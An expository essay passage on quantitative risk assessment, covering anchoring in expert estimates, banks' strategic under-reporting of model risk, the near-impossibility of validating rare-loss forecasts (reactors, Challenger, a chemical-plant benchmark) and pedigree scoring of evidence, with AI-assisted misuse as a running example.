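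An expert scored on seed questions can see the answers, recalculate the score and argue that a question was unfair. Others can check whether the estimate changes much with equal weights, no cut-off or a different set of questions. In the example with nine bold experts, the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion was 0.025% or 0.25% depending on the weights, and a decision-maker ought to see both figures. The analyst also has to choose the seed questions and the cut-off rule before seeing anyone's estimate of the loss. Otherwise the analyst could easily pick questions that favor the expert with the most convenient estimate.

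## Anchoring and inputs chosen for the result they give

An analyst can also choose a model's inputs to get a particular result, as Bejtlich complained. Anchoring differs in that it needs no motive. Suppose an expert would have put the yearly chance of the AI-assisted attack at 10%, but has just read last year's estimate of 5% and honestly settles on 8%. Another expert believes the chance is 5% but enters 3%, because 5% would commit the company to an expensive safeguard. A reviewer could easily confuse the two cases, because both numbers look plausible. Hiding last year's estimate would reduce anchoring, but it wouldn't stop an expert who knows which result the company needs.

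### How far a number can pull an estimate

In the classic anchoring experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in a group that got the number 10 and 45% in a group that got 65. A 55-point difference in the starting number moved the median estimate by 20 points, or about 36% of that difference. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

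Other experiments have found the same effect many times. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman asked Berkeley students to estimate 15 quantities. According to a summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 53 students gave estimates without an anchor, and another 103 gave theirs after seeing a low or high value taken from the range of those answers. Estimates shifted toward the anchor on all 15 quantities. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found significant anchoring in seven of eight tasks, though waking people at night did not make it worse.

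The anchors in a risk model are usually more relevant than a random number. In *Fooling with facts* (2019), 549 people predicted future events after seeing a numerical hint, usually a past value of the same quantity. The hints had a large effect on the predictions, probably because they seemed relevant. This is harder to call a mistake, since last year's value is evidence about this year's. How much weight it should get depends on how fast the quantity is changing, which nobody knows well for AI misuse.

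Expertise gives limited protection against anchoring. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, real estate agents who toured a house valued it higher when they had seen a higher listing price. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) likewise concludes from earlier research that experienced people are anchored in their own fields. Training seems to help somewhat. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) found that a workshop on biases in judgment reduced the effect of an anchor but didn't eliminate it.

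### Where anchors enter a risk model

Last year's figure is the most obvious anchor. Suppose that figure was 5%, and new evidence alone would lead a panel to say 15%. If the old figure pulls the panel's estimate toward it by 36% of the gap, as the wheel did, the panel will say about 11%. If the risk then stays the same, the estimate will catch up in a few years. If the risk doubles every year, each estimate will be anchored to one that was already too low, and the panel's figures will stay about 22% lower than they would be without the anchor.

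That error is small next to the uncertainty in most of these inputs. But everyone who has seen the same figure is likely to err in the same direction, so averaging the panel's answers won't remove the error. The same is true of a baseline that the analyst supplies, as SaferAI does for its experts, and of the first opinion voiced in a meeting. The choice of units may also matter. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* cites a finding that an anchor of "7,300 m" drew higher estimates than "7.3 km", so a briefing that mentions a loss of $1,000 million might draw higher estimates than one that mentions $1 billion.

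The question itself can contain an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values that the truth had only a 10% chance of falling below, or only a 10% chance of exceeding. They showed the median answers to a second group and asked for the odds that the truth was above or below each value. The odds should have been 9 to 1, but the median answer was 3 to 1, perhaps because people started from even odds or from the value in the question. In the running example, an expert who names $1 billion as the loss with a 5% chance of being exceeded might well give a probability above 5% if the analyst asks directly how likely a larger loss is. The direct question gave better calibrated answers in this experiment, but starting from even odds could be a serious problem when the right answer is one in 40,000.

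People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that stated ranges are too narrow because people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it. This explanation is doubtful because people gave better ranges when they started from a middle value in the 1975 experiment on question order.

Their point that people overestimate the chance of a chain of events is more useful to modelers. People preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on drawing a single red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance). They seem to have anchored on the 90%. An expert may likewise overestimate the chance that an attack needing seven steps will succeed. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects this, which is one of the better arguments for building a model at all.

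### Moving the result with reasonable changes

Suppose the company has promised to add a safeguard if the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion exceeds 0.1%. The original estimates give 0.25%. An analyst who wants to avoid the safeguard reconsiders two of those estimates.

| Yearly chance of attack | 90% interval for the loss | Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
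| 5% | $10 million to $1 billion | 0.25% | $13 million |
| 3% | $10 million to $1 billion | 0.15% | $8 million |
| 5% | $10 million to $500 million | 0.065% | $7 million |
| 3% | $10 million to $500 million | 0.04% | $4 million |

A reviewer could find either change reasonable. The forecasting tournament gave little reason to think that most experts can tell 5% from 3%, and no records of comparable attacks support $1 billion over $500 million. But together the changes cut the result to less than a sixth of its original value. Lowering the top of the range has the larger effect because it reduces the median loss to $71 million and makes the tail thinner. The chance that an attack, if it happens, causes a loss above $1 billion falls from 5% to 1.3%.

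Splitting an estimate into parts gives a motivated analyst more room to adjust the result. The 5%, for example, could come from one serious attempt every two years with a 10% chance of success. Changing those inputs to one attempt every three years and a 9% chance gives 3%. If the 0.25% is the product of five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of 3, cutting every guess by a third keeps each one well inside its range but lowers the result to 0.03%.

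An analyst can bias a risk estimate downward without lying, by looking for mistakes when the result is alarming and stopping when it is comfortable. The analyst will then find the errors that raised the estimate and miss the ones that lowered it. There can also be pressure to overestimate risk, since a company that sells safeguards gains from a high estimate.

### What banks reported when their models set their costs

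Banks provide the best evidence of how much this happens. Regulators require banks to hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and have let large banks calculate part of the requirement with their own models. Capital is expensive to raise, so a lower risk estimate saves the bank money.

The most famous case is that of JPMorgan Chase, whose traders worked under limits on value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. In January 2012, a portfolio of credit derivatives in the bank's Chief Investment Office exceeded both the office's limit and the bank's. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the office hurriedly adopted a new model while still over the limit. The new model halved the portfolio's VaR, which ended the breach and let the traders take more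 risk. In May, the bank returned to the old model after finding that the new one relied on error-prone manual data entry and contained calculation errors. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

The office's analysts had concluded that the old model overstated risk, and they may have believed it. Their motive is clearer in their emails about capital. Each position fell under one of two capital calculations, depending largely on the type of trade. Patrick Hagan, the office's head of quantitative analysis, proposed dividing the positions in whatever way gave the lowest total. Colleagues warned him not to put such things in email, and the bank then let him design the initial split. In February, one of the two calculations had put the possible yearly loss at $6.3 billion, a figure that staff in the office dismissed as "garbage".

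Banks seem to have reported too little risk when they could least afford the capital that higher figures would have required. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) examined 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian institutions between 2002 and 2013. They counted the days on which a bank lost more than its reported VaR, which should happen on about one trading day in 100 however risky the bank is. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more of these days in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter.

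Another possible explanation is that the banks with the weakest models also lost the most capital in the financial crisis. To test this, Begley and colleagues used a regulatory threshold. A bank with up to four bad days in a year avoids extra scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank with five already faces much of that, so it has less to lose from another bad day. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many bad days in the next quarter as banks just below it. Bad models staying bad could explain some of that gap, but the main result held when the researchers controlled for earlier bad days.

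*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares German banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default within a year. Germany introduced model-based capital rules for loans in 2007, and banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year while only one bank's estimate affected its required capital. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. Interest rates on those loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew the risk. If the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital for such loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. Similarly, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that among banks sharing the same loans, those with less capital reported lower risk.

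In Germany, the underestimates were concentrated in new loans. In 2009, default estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Banks don't seem to have lowered their old estimates, since an existing loan's estimated chance of default didn't change significantly when it moved to the new system. The underestimates were worst where banks had the most discretion and the most to gain. Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks used the discretion the rules gave them.

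### Why regulators withdrew some of the models

The banking category closest to the running example is operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. Banks used to calculate capital for it with their own models. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed ending this in its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016). It said the models were complex and hard to compare, and that their variety had made capital calculations more variable, which had eroded confidence in the results. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) confirmed the decision and added that the sources of operational losses, such as fines for misconduct, are hard to predict with internal models. Banks now must use one formula based on their income and ten years of their own losses.

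The committee said that banks have an incentive to minimize risk estimates whenever internal models set their capital, though it didn't accuse banks of manipulating these particular models. For other kinds of risk, it kept many models but added a floor, so a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give.

A formula is harder to manipulate, but it can still be wrong. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, found that the committee's proposed formula did not respond properly when a bank's risk changed. Peters and two co-authors (2016) called it unstable and insensitive to risk, and argued for keeping internal models and standardizing them. A formula based on past losses would be of little use for a catastrophe that has never happened. The committee's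 decision is a good precedent against letting a company's own model of rare losses determine what the company must spend, but it gives much less reason to stop the company from using such a model for its own planning.

### Whether ratings are any safer

Defenders of simulation reply that people can manipulate heat-map ratings too, and that nobody will notice. A manager who wants a risk to be yellow can call its likelihood "medium" without giving a reason. A grid is harder to manipulate in one respect, because a manager has to move a risk into another category to change its color. On the grid that put every probability up to 30% in the lowest category, changing 5% to 3% would not affect the rating.

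But the bank studies support the defenders. Behn and colleagues could catch the German banks only because each bank had written down a probability, which the researchers could compare with actual defaults and with another bank's estimate. Ratings of "low" would have been much harder to dispute. Rare catastrophes have no default rate to check estimates against, but two people can still compare their numbers and see which input they disagree about.

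### Evidence for the defenses

In the IDEA protocol, experts give their first estimates privately, so the first speaker can't anchor everyone else, but the discussion that follows can still anchor their second estimates. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, people who had already given their own estimates changed them by 21.4% on average after seeing an anchor. Some change after a discussion is reasonable because a colleague's figure may contain real information, so the analyst should report both rounds. An analyst can also measure how much last year's figure anchors the estimates by showing it to a randomly chosen half of the panel. These methods don't stop experts who want a particular result from skewing their estimates, which they can do as easily in private as in public.

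Fixing the inputs before anyone sees the output is meant to stop people from choosing inputs for the result they give. The evidence for this rule is indirect. Banks' estimates were lowest where low estimates paid best. The rule works best for complicated models, because people can work out a simple model's output in advance. In the running example, anyone can multiply 5% by 5% without running the simulation. The rule also doesn't prevent people from choosing new inputs to get the result they want. JPMorgan eventually ruled that a trade had to stay under whichever calculation the office had first assigned it to, but the office could still assign new trades in the way that gave the lowest total. In Germany, too, the problem came mostly from new loans.

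A log of changes takes little effort to keep, and it can reveal a pattern that no single change would. If honest revisions are as likely to raise the result as to lower it, ten in a row that lower it would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. But an analyst who began with deliberately cautious inputs would also make revisions that mostly lower the result, so the pattern isn't proof. Someone also has to read the log. JPMorgan told its regulator about the new VaR model and its much lower results in routine notices, and the regulator asked no questions. Investors had less chance to notice, because the bank's April filing gave a VaR for the office only $3 million above the previous quarter's and didn't mention that a different model had produced it. Printing the old model's result beside the new one would have made the change obvious. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations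 recommended that regulators investigate models that substantially lower estimated risk.

Independent re-estimation has the strongest support, because researchers detected the bias in bank loans in essentially the same way. The people doing it must gain nothing from a low figure and must not have seen the original one, since they may anchor on it. They also need some power, because a second opinion can be ignored, as JPMorgan's traders ignored the $6.3 billion warning.

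### When an AI developer models its own product

Like the banks, a developer that estimates the risk of its own model has wide discretion over the inputs and may benefit from a low result, which could let it release a product sooner or skip a safeguard. Researchers could check the banks' estimates against thousands of loans and trading days, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Evidence of under-reporting would have to come from other comparisons, such as between the risk a developer states in its safety report and the risk it describes to its insurers.

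The order of work matters most for a company in this position. The developer should commit to the 0.1% rule before anyone makes an estimate. An outside group should then choose the experts, collect their ranges privately without showing them last year's result, and lock the ranges before running the risk model. The developer could still correct mistakes afterward, as long as it published the results from before and after each correction. But the outsiders would still depend on the developer for facts such as how often the AI model refuses harmful requests, and if the developer paid them, they would have a reason to please it.

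A floor like Basel's could add further protection. If the outside group arrives at 0.25% and the developer at 0.04%, a floor set at 72.5% of the outside group's figure would raise the developer's to about 0.18%, and the safeguard would still be required. But the banks' floor is calculated from published formulas that apply to every bank. A floor for AI misuse would depend on another panel's guesses, so the result could depend on who sits on that panel.

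## Why forecasts of rare losses can hardly be checked against events

An outside panel can stop a developer from choosing convenient inputs, but the panel may still be wrong. Checking its curve against later losses above $1 billion would take centuries.

Suppose the panel's curve gives such a loss a 0.25% chance each year, and the true chance is 1.25%, as in the earlier case where the expert's 90% range was really a 50% range. With p for the yearly chance, the chance of at least one such loss in n years is

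1 − (1 − p)^n

| Years of observation | Chance of at least one loss if the panel is right (0.25%) | Chance if the truth is 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 22% | 72% |
| 240 | 45% | 95% |

It would take about 240 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one loss. The panel's own curve implies a 45% chance of a loss in that time, so seeing one would hardly refute the curve. A test that rejected the wrong curve 95% of the time and a correct one at most 5% of the time would need more than 700 years of observations.

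An observer can also change their mind gradually, but even a long quiet period is very weak evidence for the panel's curve. Each year without a loss raises the odds in its favor by about 1% (0.9975 divided by 0.9875). Someone who began with even odds between the two curves would, after 20 quiet years, give the panel's curve a 55% chance of being right. A $1 billion attack next year would be real evidence against the panel's curve, because it would cut those odds by a factor of five and cancel about 160 quiet years.

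All of this assumes that the true chance of a loss stays the same for centuries. AI models, criminals and defenses change so quickly that next year's result will reflect a somewhat different risk from this year's.

### Common losses and extreme ones

A bank can test its daily risk estimates much faster. If its value-at-risk is right, losses should exceed that figure on only two or three of a year's 250 trading days. If the true chance of such a bad day is 5% instead of 1%, which is also a fivefold error, the bank will have about 12. More than 99% of the time it will have at least five, enough to alert its regulators. A bank with a correct model would have that many in only about 11% of years. (Real bad days cluster in crises, which makes the test somewhat less reliable.)

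The same test, called a backtest, fails for extreme losses. Suppose a bank's model predicts that losses will exceed a certain amount on one trading day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years. If the model is correct, 97.5% of years will have no such day. But even if such days are five times as likely as the model predicts, 88% of years will have none. So a bank can pass its backtest because its model predicts common losses well, even if the model is badly wrong about the losses that could ruin the bank.

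Engineers who certify aircraft software have the same problem in a more extreme form. For some equipment on civil aircraft, they require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. That isn't an absurd demand, since in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that nobody can establish it by testing. Suppose an observer begins with no view about how reliable a system is, then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

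t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

In the running example, 20 years without a $1 billion loss would by themselves support a chance of 1 in 21, or nearly 5%, for the following year. Supporting 0.25% would take 399 such years. Other ways of representing an observer's initial ignorance give different figures, but as Littlewood and Strigini say, they don't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Anyone who believes the 0.25% estimate today is relying mostly on the panel's reasoning and very little on the loss record.

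Faster computers have helped with part of this by letting engineers run far more simulated tests, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. But it is then uncertain whether the test setup is trustworthy. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a planned British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than the one built for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years before.

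### What happened to the reactor estimates

Nuclear power has one of the longest records for testing such estimates, because hundreds of reactors run at once. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic assessment of accidents at nuclear plants. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the Reactor Safety Study's general method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group couldn't say whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It reached these conclusions by checking the data and the reasoning, without waiting for an accident. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, and two months later a reactor core at Three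 Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American power reactors had by then run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years, so at the study's estimated rate, the chance of a melt by that date was below 5%.

The worldwide record up to the Fukushima accident in 2011 covers roughly 15,000 reactor-years. Whether it refutes the study depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | Number | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 |
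|---|---|---|
| Every melted core (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima) | 5 | 0.1% |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 4% |
| Accidents, without Chernobyl | 2 | 17% |

Each count is defensible. The three Fukushima reactors failed because of one tsunami, so they weren't independent. The study was about American plants, so someone could leave out Chernobyl, a Soviet design. Leaving out Fukushima for the same reason would leave only the melt at Three Mile Island. The record does suggest that 1 in 20,000 was too low for the world's reactors as they were built and run. But someone could defend the figure by choosing which reactors to count, just as an analyst can choose inputs. Operators also changed their plants and training after Three Mile Island, so the risk wasn't constant over the 15,000 years.

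### The Space Shuttle

Before the *Challenger* accident of 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. *Challenger* was lost on the program's 25th flight. At the managers' rate, the chance of any loss by then was about 1 in 4,000, so a single accident was enough to discredit their figure.

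Events are much less useful for choosing between estimates that are closer together. Near the end of the program, NASA's analysts used what they had learned about the vehicle to estimate the risk of past flights at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest and about 1 in 90 for the latest. Suppose we had only the record of the first 25 flights, which included one loss, and wanted to know which figure applied to them. The chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights is 20% if the risk is 1 in 10, and 21% if it is 1 in 90. The record gives almost no reason to prefer either figure, although one risk is nine times the other. NASA based its later figure for the early flights on engineering knowledge about weak parts, and the accident count neither confirms nor contradicts it.

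### Several teams, one chemical plant

Comparing different teams' estimates can expose some bad ones without waiting for accidents. If several teams assess the same plant and their answers differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one team must be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, whatever the true value is. European researchers have organized several such comparisons.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an exercise in which seven teams from industry, universities and government bodies analyzed a real ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. The teams received the same documents, visited the site together, shared the answers to their questions and agreed on 11 accidents that they would all assess. Some of the results from the report's final summary are below.

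| Accident | Lowest yearly frequency | Highest yearly frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch refrigerated pipe | 0.8 in a million | 4.6 in a million | 6 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 0.01 in a million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 13 in a million | 8,000 in a million | 615 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 0.15 in a million | 2,100 in a million | 14,000 |

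The teams also disagreed about the damage. Their estimates of how far a dangerous concentration of ammonia would spread from a ruptured ship's tank ranged from 65 meters to 10 kilometers.

Some of the spread came from teams answering slightly different questions. For one feed pipe, one team considered 10 meters and another 1,000. Teams also included different causes of failure, used different databases, and sometimes took different numbers from the same database. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that how the scenario was defined and what the analysts assumed were probably the most important source of uncertainty, since the physics was mostly well understood. They mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between teams, the same overconfidence that individual experts show.

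Rae, Alexander and McDermid review this exercise, an earlier one and a later one in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (2014). Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini ran the later one in Central and Eastern Europe (*Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, 2007). Teams' answers commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and some differed by a factor of a million. Rae and colleagues found no study with contrary results. They compare these differences with the margins in a later US reactor study, where they say two of the five plants met a safety target by a factor of ten. A margin of ten gives little reassurance if another competent team could easily have got an answer a thousand times higher.

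Six of the seven teams in the ammonia exercise estimated probabilities, and they largely agreed about which accidents were most and least likely. All six put the bursting of a truck's tank last. Most of them would have given a plant manager similar advice about which accident to prevent first, but they might have given a regulator opposite answers about whether the plant's risk was below a fixed limit.

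These exercises are rare. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, observe that several industries use quantitative risk analysis widely, but there is much less research on whether it is valid. Some critics' claims are no better supported. Rae and colleagues traced one such claim, that a common technique underestimates risk "often by many orders of magnitude", to a source that offered it only as a hypothetical.

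### Testing pieces of the forecast

Defenders of quantitative modeling can accept nearly all of this and still say that analysts can test a forecast in parts. Reactors rarely melt down, but their pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to count the failures. For AI misuse, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest comparing a model's estimates with uplift studies, incident data and expert forecasts.

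Comparing parts of a model with observed failures can expose errors before a catastrophe happens. If a model says that a certain kind of failure happens once in a century and it has already happened three times this decade, something is wrong. But a model can pass these comparisons and still be badly wrong. When data confirm four of the five factors in a product, an error by a factor of 100 in the fifth makes the product wrong by the same factor. The way the parts fit together usually comes from the design itself, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, so it leaves out whatever the designers failed to think of. And an analyst who corrects the parts to match the data can't then use the same data to confirm them. Rae and colleagues make this complaint about the American comparisons for nuclear plants, which fed the observed failures back into the larger calculation.

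Smaller losses offer another partial test, which can help distinguish the two curves at the start of this section. Both curves give the attack a 5% yearly chance, so counting attacks cannot separate them. They differ only in how widely the losses spread. On the panel's curve, 5% of attacks cost less than $10 million, and on the wider one 25% do. If the lognormal shape is right, an attack that cost only $3 million would therefore count against the panel's curve by a factor of five, the same as one that cost $3 billion. But with an average of one attack every 20 years, this evidence would accumulate slowly.

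Near misses happen more often than disasters. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), a review article, quotes two investigators who studied a Chicago hospital that lost its entire pharmacy database one night and had to rebuild patients' medication records from printouts. They regarded such accidents as signs of a potential for disaster deeper in the system. But it is hard to know how often a near miss would have ended in disaster. Before *Challenger*, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after several flights. Some of them took it as a warning, while managers thought it showed that the seals had some margin, since every one of those shuttles had come home. The same damage could raise or lower an estimate of the risk, depending on how close to failure the seals were judged to have come. So near misses can show that a route to catastrophe exists and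 that a figure such as 1 in 100,000 is implausible, but turning them into a yearly probability requires another guess.

### Testing the forecasters and comparing models

Questions that resolve within months test the people who make the estimates, but mostly on ordinary events, as with the seed questions. Pooling rare events tests their estimates of rare losses more directly. An organization that tracked 100 unrelated scenarios, each with a stated chance of 0.25% a year, would need about seven years, instead of 700 for a single scenario, to find out that the true chances were five times higher on average. A government that keeps a national list of risks could do this if it stated probabilities. The result would show whether its analysts tend to give figures that are too low, but not whether the figure for AI-assisted attacks was wrong, because good estimates for floods and train crashes could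 hide that error in the average.

A method's record has the same limitation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer who started with no opinion should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next. After ten successes, that is about 92%. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure resemblance for software.

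Comparing independent models gives the clearest results of these tests, at least when the models disagree, as the ammonia store showed. Agreement is harder to interpret. In experiments where separate teams wrote software for the same task, combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if they had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody, so where one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Similarly, risk analysts who read the same papers and use the same databases will probably make some of the same mistakes. If three teams all put the chance of a $1 billion attack near 0.25%, an arithmetical slip or an eccentric assumption is unlikely, but all three may have overlooked the same kind of attack.

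### Judging a model by the decisions it improves

Many defenders of quantitative risk assessment say that accuracy is the wrong test. When the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis answered critics in 2004, he defended the work of producing a total risk figure, not the figure itself. According to Rae and colleagues, he argued that this work helps people rank scenarios, bring together different fields, talk to one another and see where they need more research.

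The Reactor Safety Study supports him. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. The study found that smaller leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk, and Lewis's group complained in 1978 that regulators weren't paying enough attention to this finding. The accident at Three Mile Island began with an ordinary disturbance, became a small leak through a valve that stuck open, and got worse because operators misread what was happening. The study helped show where to look for risk, even though nobody could tell whether its estimate of the total risk was right. But this is only one case, and people remember it because of how it turned out.

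Rae and colleagues divide the claims for quantitative risk assessment into three. They reject the first, that its totals are accurate enough to compare with a limit. They find the second, that it is of some use, plausible but too weak to justify such an expensive technique. The third, that it improves safety more than cheaper, unquantified methods do, would justify it, but they found no evidence either way. Practitioners believe they benefit, but nobody has compared them with a control group. In principle, researchers could give some teams a full model and others a simple list of scenarios, then have independent reviewers count the serious weaknesses each group found. That would test whether modeling helps people notice problems, but it couldn't show how many catastrophes were prevented, since measuring that would require the disputed probabilities.

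### Judgments that no event could contradict

These problems are not a reason to leave the numbers out. Rae and colleagues, who are highly skeptical of the totals, say that many of the same flaws apply to unquantified assessments and are probably common in them. One team in the ammonia exercise gave no frequencies and instead counted how many independent barriers would have to fail before each accident. It ranked a burst truck tank among the most likely accidents, although the other six teams thought it the least likely. It also ranked failure of the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, although most of the others thought it the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers does not account for how strong each one is.

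They could find the mistake because the team had stated a rule. A committee that only calls an attack "very unlikely" makes a claim that is much harder to check. The phrase fits a yearly chance of 0.25% and one of 1.25%, so the committee couldn't use even 700 years of records to work out which it had meant. Feynman could ridicule the estimate that 1 in 100,000 shuttle flights would fail because it implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. He could not have made that argument against a manager who had said only that the shuttle was safe.

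Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect oppose assigning any probabilities to software failures, because they consider such probabilities impossible to establish and a temptation to self-deception. They would rather require better working practices. But they disagree with other engineers about which practices are better, and Littlewood and Strigini reply that this disagreement is about how often systems built in each way will fail.

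## Rating the evidence behind each number

Outcomes can't confirm most estimates of rare losses, but some estimates have better evidence than others. Suppose an insurer's records show 50 fires in 1,000 warehouse-years, so it estimates that a warehouse has a 5% chance of a fire next year. An expert who thinks the true chance of an AI-assisted attack is equally likely to be 1% or 9% would also estimate 5%, but with weaker evidence.

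New evidence would change the expert's estimate much more than the insurer's. One more fire in the next warehouse-year would raise the insurer's estimate from 5% to about 5.1%. One attack would raise the expert's estimate from 5% to 8.2%, because an attack is nine times as likely if the true figure is 9% as it is if the true figure is 1%. A company might sensibly sign a ten-year contract based on the insurer's estimate, but want a contract it can cancel if it had only the expert's. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed printing a rating of the evidence next to the number.

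### Scoring how a number was produced

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz, who write about the use of science in policy, proposed a scheme called NUSAP in 1990. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are familiar from any careful estimate, such as "5%, per year, give or take a factor of 3". The assessment is an expert's judgment of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree is a set of scores for how somebody produced it. van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, used these four criteria to score Dutch figures on air pollution from paint:

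| Score | Proxy (how close the measured thing is to the one wanted) | Data | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Large sample of direct measurements | Best available practice | Check against independent measurements of the same thing |
| 3 | Good fit | Small sample of direct measurements | Reliable and commonly accepted | Check against independent measurements of something closely related |
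| 2 | Well correlated | Modeled or derived data | Acceptable, with limited consensus | Check against measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary, reliability unknown | Weak or indirect check |
| 0 | Not clearly related | Crude speculation | No discernible rigor | None |

An input's strength is the average of its four scores, divided by 4 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The figure for Dutch paint imports had a strength of 0.8, but the figure for the share of polluting solvents in that paint had a strength of only 0.3. A Monte Carlo simulation estimated total emissions for 1998 at 52,000 tonnes, with 95% of results within 15% of that figure. Readers could not tell from this range that an important input was an assumption with little evidence to support it.

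Van der Sluijs and colleagues plot each input on a diagnostic diagram, with its influence on the result on one axis and the strength of its evidence on the other. Inputs with strong influence but weak evidence fall in the dangerous corner, and in the paint study the most problematic was the solvent share of imported paint. A weakly supported input does no immediate harm if it hardly affects the result, and a wide spread in a well-supported input may simply reflect something that varies a lot. The same group tried the method on an energy model with about 300 variables. After 19 experts reviewed the most important ones, three came close to the dangerous corner, including assumed population growth.

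### Weak knowledge and low confidence

Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, use words instead of scores. They call the uncertainty about part of an analysis significant if at least one of these conditions holds:

- People don't understand the phenomenon well, or models of it are missing or predict badly.
- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
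- Data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.

The uncertainty is minor only if the phenomenon is well understood, the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful and experts broadly agree. Anything between minor and significant is moderate. Later papers reversed the scale, relabeling significant uncertainty as weak knowledge and minor uncertainty as strong knowledge.

Flage and Aven's main example is a gas leak on an offshore platform. An analyst has to estimate the chance that the gas ignites, but the only available model of how gas spreads is crude. They would report the calculated probability, list the spread of the gas beside it as an uncertain factor, and rate how much a change in that factor could alter the conclusion.

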